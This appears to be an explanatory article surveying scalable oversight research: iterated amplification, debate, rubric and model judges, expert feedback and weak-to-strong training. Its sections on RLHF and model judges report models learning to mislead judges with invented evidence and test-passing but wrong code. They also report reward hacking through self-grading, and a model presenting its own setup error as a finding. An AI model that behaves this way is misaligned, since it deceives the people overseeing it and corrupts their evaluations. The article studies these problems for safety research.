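Suppose seven towns, A to G, lie in order on a ring road, so G is next to A. We want a model that gives the shortest distance between any two towns, counted in sections of road. A person can look up which towns are neighbours and label those pairs with a distance of 1, but has no labels for other pairs. After training on these labels, the model outputs "1" for neighbours and "unknown" for every other pair.

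In round one, the person wants the distance from A to C. The towns next to C are B and D, so the person asks the model how far A is from each. The model answers "1" for B and "unknown" for D. The person adds 1 for the section from B to C and gets 2. The same procedure works for every pair of towns two sections apart, and the model then trains on these answers.

In round two, the person wants the distance from A to D. The towns next to D are C and E. The model now outputs "2" for C and "unknown" for E, so the person gets 3 by going through C. The model can give every distance up to 2, so E must be at least 3 away from A, and the route through E can't be shorter. After training on these answers, the model can give every distance on the map in one step, although nobody provided a label greater than 1. A real experiment would use many maps, so that the model had to learn to find distances instead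 of memorising them.

Mistakes can spread in the same way. If the model had wrongly answered "1" for A to E in round two, the person would have calculated a distance of 2 from A to D, and the model would have trained on that error. The person can prevent some of these mistakes by checking basic facts, such as whether A and E are neighbours. Christiano and colleagues included such checks in their version of the problem.

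### Five tasks with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the model had to find the shortest path through a random network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. In another, it was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after repeating the shuffle up to 63 times. To find an item's position after 20 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 10, then where an item starting there would be after 10 more. The other three tasks involved variables defined in terms of each other, sums over all inputs that match a pattern, and labels shared by groups of connected points.

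A short computer program took the place of the person who would split the questions and combine the answers. It could also look up basic facts, such as whether a link connects two points. The researchers knew the correct answers to all the questions but did not use them to train the model by amplification. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says the tasks have direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know".

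For comparison, the researchers trained a second model directly on the correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly, though it took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification called the splitting program between 6,000 times (for the variables task) and 24,000 times (for shortest paths), few enough that a person could feasibly do the work instead. The problems got harder whenever the model could predict at least 85% of the combined answers, so the schedule for raising the difficulty didn't need correct answers either.

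Accuracy fell a little with each level because the model was always slightly less accurate than the combined system it was imitating, and that system was slightly less accurate on a question than the model was on the question's parts. The losses stayed small on these tasks, where the program always split the questions correctly. The experiments show that the loop can work without an outside score when someone has a correct way of splitting the problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

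### Summarising whole books

The main early test on natural language was summarising novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could process only about 1,500 words at a time. The books they trained it on averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one, using summaries of the earlier text as context. It then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until there was one summary of the whole book.

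Paid labellers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They also compared pairs of the model's summaries, and a reward model trained on these comparisons provided the reward for reinforcement learning. Labellers judged each summary only against the text that the model had been given, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. This saved time, because reading and summarising a whole book took a labeller more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

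To test the finished system, the researchers did need people who had read the books. They chose 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human summaries averaged about 6, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), and most of the model's were much worse.

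Many of the summaries read like lists of events. Others contained mistakes because the model read one passage at a time. In a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage, so it reported a marriage proposal. A labeller at the next level up, who saw only the summaries, would have had no reason to doubt it.

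Wu and colleagues found that summaries of whole books got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, which they attribute to errors building up from level to level. Training on the higher levels did not help as expected. A model trained only on the opening section of each book did about as well as one trained on all levels, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers could not explain this drop. One possible cause is that the training signal got worse at higher levels, since labellers agreed with each other less when working from less coherent summaries.

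The researchers would have liked labellers to consult the original text when the summaries were confusing, but GPT-3 could not read enough text at once to do the same. They also tested only part of iterated amplification. A program split the books in a fixed way, and the researchers left out the distillation step, which would have trained a model to summarise a whole book in one go.

### How errors add up

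Suppose a question splits into 20 parts and the model gets each part right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and every part must be right, the final answer is right only 67% of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). If each of the 20 parts depends on 20 smaller parts, there are 400 chances to make a mistake, and the final answer is almost always wrong.

One remedy is to ask for each part several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, keep asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

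1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.98 and a lead of three votes, the chance of accepting a wrong answer falls from 1 in 50 to less than 1 in 100,000.

| Parts that must all be right | One answer per part | Three-vote lead per part |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 99.98% |
| 400 | 0.03% | 99.7% |

Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where you move a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time and accepted a move once it had a three-vote lead. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

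This is strong evidence that errors don't have to build up, but only for a certain type of task. Every prompt included the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model only had to follow a method, not find one. Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. A hundred copies of a model that read only the same page of *Pride and Prejudice* might all draw the same wrong conclusion from a marriage proposal. Even in the Towers of Hanoi, some moves repeatedly produced the same errors. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, which were often signs of confused reasoning.

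Errors can also build up over rounds of training, because the model learns from its own answers. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, though their method didn't split questions into easier ones. They trained small models on mazes with solutions of up to nine steps, then repeatedly had the models solve slightly longer mazes and trained them on the answers. If they used all the answers, each round's mistakes made the next round worse until training collapsed. The models learned to solve mazes of up to 30 steps when the researchers kept only the answers that three separately trained models agreed on.

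The 67% calculation is also too pessimistic for many real questions. A comparison of two transit designs can still be right despite a poor estimate of maintenance costs, and a person who sees that two answers contradict each other can ask more questions. How quickly errors build up therefore depends on how much the final answer relies on each part and whether anyone would notice a mistake in it.

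### Can people split the questions that matter?

Evans and colleagues call it a "strong assumption" that people can split every hard task into slightly easier ones. Some judgements depend on many details that seem unimportant on their own. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which love or resentment builds through small hints. Each hint is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so a model that reads only the summaries will miss one of the book's main themes. In a mystery, a detail from chapter two may matter only because of what happens in the last chapter.

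Splitting a question well can also be harder than answering the parts. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that models could solve nearly all of a set of school maths problems when someone gave them the right smaller problems. But someone who can split a maths problem into parts they can solve has more or less solved it already. Examples of how to split maths problems also didn't help models with questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires asking when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented. If a person has to split questions for a superhuman model, the person's understanding may limit what the model can learn.

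Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a question only has to help "at all", even if it is inefficient. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one copy, their answers are still useful for training. The copies can work one after another, so the parts don't have to be independent. They also don't have the conflicting interests that make human organisations hard to manage, and even human organisations often do much better than individuals. As the model improves, it can also help find the smaller questions. The splitting is only a way to produce training examples, so the trained model can consider a question as a whole.

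These are good reasons to think the method could work with imperfect splitting, but small gains add up only if distillation preserves them. If amplification makes the answers 10% better and distillation then makes them 10% worse, the model ends the round slightly worse than it started (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). Test games between versions of AlphaGo Zero would have revealed this problem. With transit designs, somebody would have to judge whether the new model's answers were better than the old one's, and the method exists because people find such answers hard to judge.

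### Training on split questions since 2025

Several groups have recently trained models to split questions, but mostly on tasks where they can check the final answer. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model earns a reward when its smaller questions help another model reach the correct answer. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) uses a similar reward and also requires the model to produce a minimum number of smaller problems. Without this rule, the model stopped producing useful ones and went back to solving the original problem directly.

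*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that hands parts of a task to copies of itself. The researchers can check the final result, but the smaller tasks "carry no ground truth" because the model invents them while working. They therefore train the model to write criteria for judging the smaller tasks, and they found that this also makes it better at doing them.

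A related approach trains models on easier versions of a problem instead of on its parts. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had a small model write and solve simpler variants of difficult integrals. Its accuracy on undergraduate-level integrals rose from 1% to 82%. Integration suits this approach because a computer can check a proposed answer numerically.

Iterated amplification starts with reliable answers to the easiest questions and has none for the hardest. Recent work on splitting questions mostly starts with a known final answer and uses it to work out which smaller questions were useful. This work shows that models can learn to split problems well, but it doesn't test whether splitting can make up for a missing final answer. Iterated amplification is one of several proposals for scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise models more capable than they are. *Comprehension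 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, as of October 2026, there had been progress on such methods in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

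## Human judges who know less than the model

When no rules determine which of a task's outputs are right, developers often ask people which ones they prefer and train a reward model on the answers. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they can't, a wrong output that looks right can receive as much reward as a correct one.

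Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and judges approve 90% of its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones. The judges then approve 65.5% of the answers overall (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.41). If the model learns to defend its wrong answers so well that judges approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 77.5%, although the model is still right only half the time. The model could also reach that approval rate by raising its accuracy from 50% to about 74%, but learning to argue better may be a lot easier.

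### Approval without accuracy

The 41% and 65% come from a real experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval in two tasks with known answers, then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Three to five people with no time limit had established the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and the model chose one and argued for it. The judges were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide.

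In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. A program was correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average. The judges were ten students who knew the programming language. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

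For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because the students in a trial run wrote only two or three simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 among the students themselves.

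Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the judges approved more of their outputs and made more mistakes.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

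The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of its mistakes can't explain the rise. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than random guessing.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. The outputs had changed. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which is easy to spot. After training, its arguments were consistent, and it invented evidence that judges found convincing. One judge agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

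The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one case, its program passed all the student's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program failed at least one of the student's tests, though it passed 58.3% of the official ones.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models did become more accurate, and their mistakes fooled judges far less often. The problem was therefore the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general.

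Probes, which are small programs that try to classify a model's behaviour from its internal activity, didn't help either. An earlier probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at detecting bad programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. A similar probe did little better than chance on the model that had accidentally learned to mislead.

There are reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and are now several generations old. The judges were rushed, and Wen and colleagues did not test more capable ones. In the programming task, the researchers designed the reward to be about as shallow as the students' checks, so it is not very surprising that the model learned to get past them. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss, because developers used that kind of data in practice and nobody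 had designed it to be exploited.

### Sandwiching

Researchers need a way to find out whether some form of assistance makes weak judges better. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed testing it on tasks where a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The method is known as sandwiching because the model is between the two groups. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then score the result. If it is poor, the researchers change the form of assistance and try again.

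Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran an early test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered exam questions on specialist subjects, and QuALITY questions about passages they didn't have enough time to read. They could discuss each question with a chatbot that was often wrong. Existing answer keys took the place of the experts. Participants who used the chatbot did better than both people working alone and the chatbot alone.

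So people can get useful help from a model that they have good reason to distrust. They can ask it to explain itself, notice when two of its replies conflict, and combine what it tells them with what they already know. Wen's judges could do none of this, since they each read a single argument and couldn't reply. But Bowman and colleagues did not train their chatbot to persuade the participants, so we can't tell from their result whether people would still benefit after thousands of rounds of training that rewarded the chatbot for convincing them.

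### How debate works

Debate is a more structured way to help a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In its usual form it goes like this:

1. A judge receives a question and two possible answers.
2. Two copies of a strong model each receive one of the answers to defend.
3. Each writes an argument, reads the other's, and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
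4. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer.
5. If the debate is part of training, the winning debater gets the reward.

Each debater earns a reward for exposing the other's errors, so the judge no longer has to find them alone. If one debater in the reading task invents a statistic, the other can point out that it isn't in the passage.

All this depends on a true answer being easier to defend than a false one, which may not always be the case. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which a debater makes a long argument for a false conclusion, and the opponent knows that something is wrong with it but can't find the faulty step. The judge then has little basis for deciding who is right.

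### Where debate helped and where it didn't

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on QuALITY in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters had the full story, while the judges had only the question, the two answers and the debate. Debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text word for word. Judges could therefore trust that a marked quotation was genuine, but not that it represented the story fairly.

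| Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 88% |

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so the judges knew almost nothing without the debate. Accuracy also rose when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive. Wen and colleagues found the opposite for a single model arguing unopposed, even though both experiments used QuALITY, which suggests that having an opponent matters a great deal. The comparison is loose, however, because the models and time limits were different. Another difference is that Khan and colleagues made their debaters persuasive mainly by generating several arguments and picking the one a judge model rated highest, which optimizes for persuasiveness less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

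*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Weaker language models stood in for human judges. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it, and with having the judge answer alone.

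Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend an answer picked at random. Compared with a judge working alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results on other tasks were mixed. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier work.

A debater can help a judge who lacks a text by giving one checked quotation, but no quotation can supply the ability missing in a judge who has already seen the whole of a mathematics problem and is bad at mathematics. People overseeing a superhuman model will often lack ability in this way, and this is where the evidence for debate is weakest.

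Supervision is even harder on tasks where there is no clear standard of success and people's judgements tend to be wrong in the same direction. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, and its main example is AI safety research. The paper concludes that it is unclear whether debate, iterated amplification or a related proposal would work on such tasks.

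### Asking less of the judge

Another approach is to give weak judges an easier task. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticised a stronger model's answer without deciding whether it was right, and the stronger model then revised the answer. Even a vague criticism such as "check the boundary case" can help, because the stronger model may be able to fix the problem once directed to it.

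On 60 problems from a mathematics competition for American school students, the weak model alone solved 40% and the strong model alone solved 71.7%. With the weak model's criticism, the strong model solved 75%, which is two more problems. The gain was also small on difficult science questions, where a different strong model went from 50.5% to 52.0%. The largest gain was on IFEval, where accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. IFEval tests whether replies follow instructions that a program can check, such as a required format.

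Some of that improvement probably comes from simply getting a second attempt. In one version of the experiment, Jin and colleagues deliberately picked criticisms that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. They gave the model 16 attempts at each IFEval task and counted a success if any attempt was right. The model succeeded on 77.8% of tasks without criticism, 88.0% with the bad criticisms, and 90.8% with ordinary ones, so even the bad criticisms brought most of the benefit. On the science questions, the model scored 83.8% without criticism, 83.3% with the bad criticisms, and 90.4% with ordinary ones, so the content of the criticism did matter there.

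Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to work without the criticism. Before training, they used two filters to remove misleading or useless criticisms. One filter kept a criticism only if the revised answer was correct, so this version of the method needs an answer key.

Experts who each know only part of a subject can also contribute. In Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama's *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, an expert rules out a wrong answer without needing to know the right one. For example, a heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease but not know what it is.

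Such partial answers can be used to estimate how often a model is wrong, even when nobody has named a correct answer. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model answers wrongly, it will have picked the ruled-out option a third of the time. So if experts rule out the model's answer on 10% of questions, the model must be wrong on about 30% of all questions. This estimate assumes that the experts are right and that they don't mostly rule out options that are obviously wrong. The second assumption may be hard to check when the true answer lies outside every expert's field.

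### Checklists and model judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often replace them with a language model that grades outputs against written criteria, called a rubric. Yang and colleagues describe this as a change in people's role, from judging each output to writing standards that a model can apply many times.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues) tested checklists as a reward for following instructions. Suppose a user asks for two mystery novels in a numbered list, with the authors, a reason for each choice and a closing "Happy reading!" A language model turns this request into five yes-or-no questions. Another model, the verifier, answers them for each reply, and the reward is the share of yes answers. A reply that leaves out only the authors earns 0.8.

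The researchers trained a model this way on about 56,000 instructions, then tested it on IFEval, whose automatic checks they had kept out of training. The score rose from 73.9% to 85.0% with their best verifier. Training directly on exact checks raised it to 88.9%, so training on the checklists produced about three quarters of the gain from exact checks.

Both the checklist and the verifier had to be good. When the researchers used the original, untrained model as the verifier, scores hardly improved. With a better verifier, the score partway through training was 75.1% using the original model's checklists and 82.4% using a stronger model's. Splitting the judgement into small questions, rather than judging the whole reply at once, helped a weaker verifier by 3.4 points but didn't help a stronger one.

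The worst result came when the model graded its own replies during training. It learned to raise its reward by answering yes more often, and its IFEval score fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues limited the problem by training the model on examples with known verdicts, collecting several votes per question and penalising generous grading. The best run reached 77.0%, but it too relied on labelled examples.

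Models may favour their own work even without a reward for doing so. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and were sometimes more biased, so a developer can't assume that a better model will be a fairer judge. In Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), models scoring stories favoured those from their own model family only slightly. The two results may both be right, because favouring one's own text is a different bias from favouring text from a related model.

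### Going back to the expert

A reward from a model judge usually helps at first, but reward hacking sets in later, and the judge's scores keep rising while the real quality falls. In the best-known study of this over-optimisation, from 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate them. RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* explains that the large model stood in for people, who are too expensive to consult throughout training. As models were trained on the smaller reward models, their scores from the large one rose for a while, then fell.

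Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, try to stop at the turning point. They assume that experts can judge the work well but have time for only a small part of it. Their basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model on the scores of a cheap judge, called the proxy.
2. Every so often, ask the expert to grade about 100 recent outputs.
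3. If the expert's scores have dropped clearly, stop and collect detailed comments on new outputs.
4. Use the comments to improve the proxy, then continue training.

They tried it on two tasks without a clear right answer. In one, a small model wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for a proposed AI safety project. The proxy was a copy of the model in training, and the "expert" was a stronger Claude model rather than a person.

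To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs and raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. They then measured what share of that gain each method that needed fewer expert scores achieved.

| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy never improved | 8% | 39% |
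| Proxy given a rubric based on the expert's comments | 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy retrained on the expert's comments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics helped with stories in the first round, but further rounds added little. For experiment plans, rubrics were no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. Retraining worked much better, and for stories it achieved the whole gain with a third as many expert grades as direct training.

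The expert's comments made a big difference. When Ye and Benton retrained the proxy only on the expert's numerical scores, the story model over-optimised within 200 steps after every update. When they retrained it only on the comments, the proxy learned as much as it did from both. A score of 62 doesn't identify what is wrong with a story, so a proxy trained only on scores may pick up on something irrelevant, such as length.

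It is less clear which outputs the expert should look at. Ye and Benton tried choosing those on which the proxy was most uncertain or disagreed most with the expert, but this worked no better than choosing at random. *Targeting Misalignment* (2025) reports savings from concentrating human feedback on outputs where the original model and the proxy disagree strongly. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) found a much larger effect with a judge that favours answers agreeing with the user. With 256 labels on outputs from the original model, one such judge had an error rate near 37%. Labels chosen by the paper's own sampling method reduced this to 2.3%. The original model seldom produced some of the outputs that needed labels, so finding them all by random choice would have taken many thousands of attempts. Ye and Benton's method may already solve part of this problem, because the expert is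 consulted repeatedly and each time looks at the model's current outputs.

The method still depends on the expert being right. When Ye and Benton trained directly on the expert's scores for too long, the models' outputs lost their variety. This was also over-optimisation, this time against the expert. The researchers had to choose the stopping point by hand because they could not identify it from the expert's scores alone.

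### Work graded by hand at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on tasks that experts grade. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff wrote down what they would expect from a human colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the model.

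*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65%. They did better on coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined, than on work that required judgement. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on its first try. In research, the models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A grader who only checked whether the report had a clear finding and supporting data might well have given it credit.

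A second round in November included newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of standard benchmarks.

If Epoch had let models do the grading, any bias towards their own output could have raised the scores. Training on those grades might also have rewarded the faults that Epoch's staff were still able to notice.

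### The people who knew the answers

All of these experiments had some way to check whether the judges were right. Without QuALITY's answer key, Wen and colleagues would have seen approval go up and might have concluded that their models were improving. They point out that developers who check a few examples by hand may miss the problem, because the same arguments can mislead them too.

The judges' disadvantages were also artificial. Researchers hid a story from the judges, limited their time, or used a weak model in place of a person, and could then remove the handicap to score the result. Nobody can do that for a task where even the best experts are weak judges.

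Epoch's grades have a ceiling for the same reason. They measure how close a model comes to what the staff would accept from a colleague. A research plan better than anything the staff could write would score at most 100%, and might score less if the staff mistook its advantages for errors.

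## Weak-to-strong training: a weaker model as the teacher

Debate, checklists and expert comments are meant to give the model better judgements to learn from. In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on the judgements as they are, mistakes included, and hope it will do the task better than the judge can. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human judge and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

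### Three models and one score

The experiment needs three models:

1. The teacher is a small model that the researchers train on correct labels for half of a dataset. It then labels the other half, with some mistakes.
2. The student is a large base model that they train on the teacher's labels.
3. The ceiling is another copy of the large model, which they train on correct labels.

The researchers then test all three on new questions with known answers. If the student is more accurate than its teacher, they call this weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it by the performance gap recovered:

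PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as it would have with correct labels, 0 means it did no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it did worse than its teacher.

The PGR formula leaves out how good the student was before training. In an experiment in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a large model answered 73.8% of general-knowledge questions correctly with no training on the task. It reached 74.7% after training on labels from a teacher that scored 43.1%, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. The PGR is high, at 0.83, but the teacher's labels produced only 12% of the improvement that correct labels did. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the student's score before training. In chess, Burns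 and colleagues found that some students of very weak teachers ended up worse than the same model without the training.

### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They tried 22 language tasks with two possible answers each, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and the task of predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a person would prefer.

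| Task | PGR from ordinary training on the teacher's labels |
|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers; often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers; up to 0.4 or more when teacher and student were close in size |
| Preferred replies | About 0.1; almost never above 0.2 |

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but the result for predicting which replies people prefer is discouraging, because that is what reward models are trained to do in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

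Some techniques improved the results, but none worked on every task. In chess, it helped to have a small model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught a still larger one. This made little difference on the language tasks and none on preferred replies. For preferred replies, training the student first on the text of the conversations, without any verdicts, added 0.1 to 0.2 to the PGR.

### How a student can beat its teacher

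Suppose a teacher labels 100 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 20 wrong because they are sarcastic and it takes them literally. A student trained on these labels could learn to recognise whether the reviewer liked the film, in which case it would be right on all 100 reviews but match only 80 of the labels. It could instead learn to recognise pleasant words, which would match all 100 labels but make it right on only 80 reviews.

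Training rewards the student for matching the labels, so it favours the second rule. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that the best possible result of plain imitation is a copy of the teacher. But a student that is a large language model has already learned a lot about whether reviewers like films. A short period of training may teach it that the labels are about this without also teaching it the teacher's mistakes. The teacher then elicits, or draws out, an ability the student already has.

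The training records fit this explanation. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. Burns and colleagues describe this as cheating because they could identify that moment only by checking the student against correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives similar advice mathematically, concluding that the teacher needs to be reasonably good and that the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

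A student can also outperform its teacher by combining its own knowledge with the teacher's. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses this to explain how a model with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. This is only possible if the two models have different knowledge.

The student's accuracy depends as much on the type of mistakes in its labels as on their number. Burns and colleagues made artificial labels by changing some of the correct answers. When they picked these answers at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, because the mistakes had no pattern to learn. When the mistakes came from a simpler model that the student could reproduce perfectly, the student hardly improved on the labels. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical account in which the student keeps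 the mistakes that fall within the overlap between the student's and teacher's internal representations.

### Letting the student disagree

One way to reduce copying is to let the student's own opinion count during training. Burns and colleagues did this with a "confidence loss", which trains the student towards a mixture of two answers:

target = (1 − α) · teacher's probability + α · student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

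Suppose the teacher gives a 30% probability that a statement is true, while the student rates it as probably true. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training makes the student more confident that the statement is true, even though the teacher rated it as probably false. Training starts with α at zero and raises it gradually to give the student time to learn the task.

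With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The researchers had balanced the datasets, so they set the rounding cut-off to make half of each batch of answers "true". On a new task, somebody would have to estimate that proportion.

The confidence loss can backfire if the student is confidently wrong. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) tested it with GPT-2 as the teacher and a much larger student on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The student scored 62.2%, below its teacher's 64.9% and far below the ceiling of 89.9%.

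### Would a human teacher be like a small model?

Burns and colleagues identify two important differences between their experiment and the situation it is meant to imitate, and both probably make the results look too good.

First, human mistakes may be easier to copy than a small model's. Large language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and are good at predicting what people will say, but they have had little training in predicting small models' mistakes. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. This may not hold for human teachers, because a larger model may be better at imitating people.

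To see how much this could matter, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the teacher's verdict to the end of every question. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. The test is extreme, since no model sees its teacher's verdict in the question in normal use, but it shows that a student can have all the necessary knowledge and still learn to repeat its teacher.

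The other difference, common to stand-in tasks, is that the student's training data may already include people's answers. For example, one of the language tasks consists of simple science questions, and GPT-4's training data very likely included similar ones.

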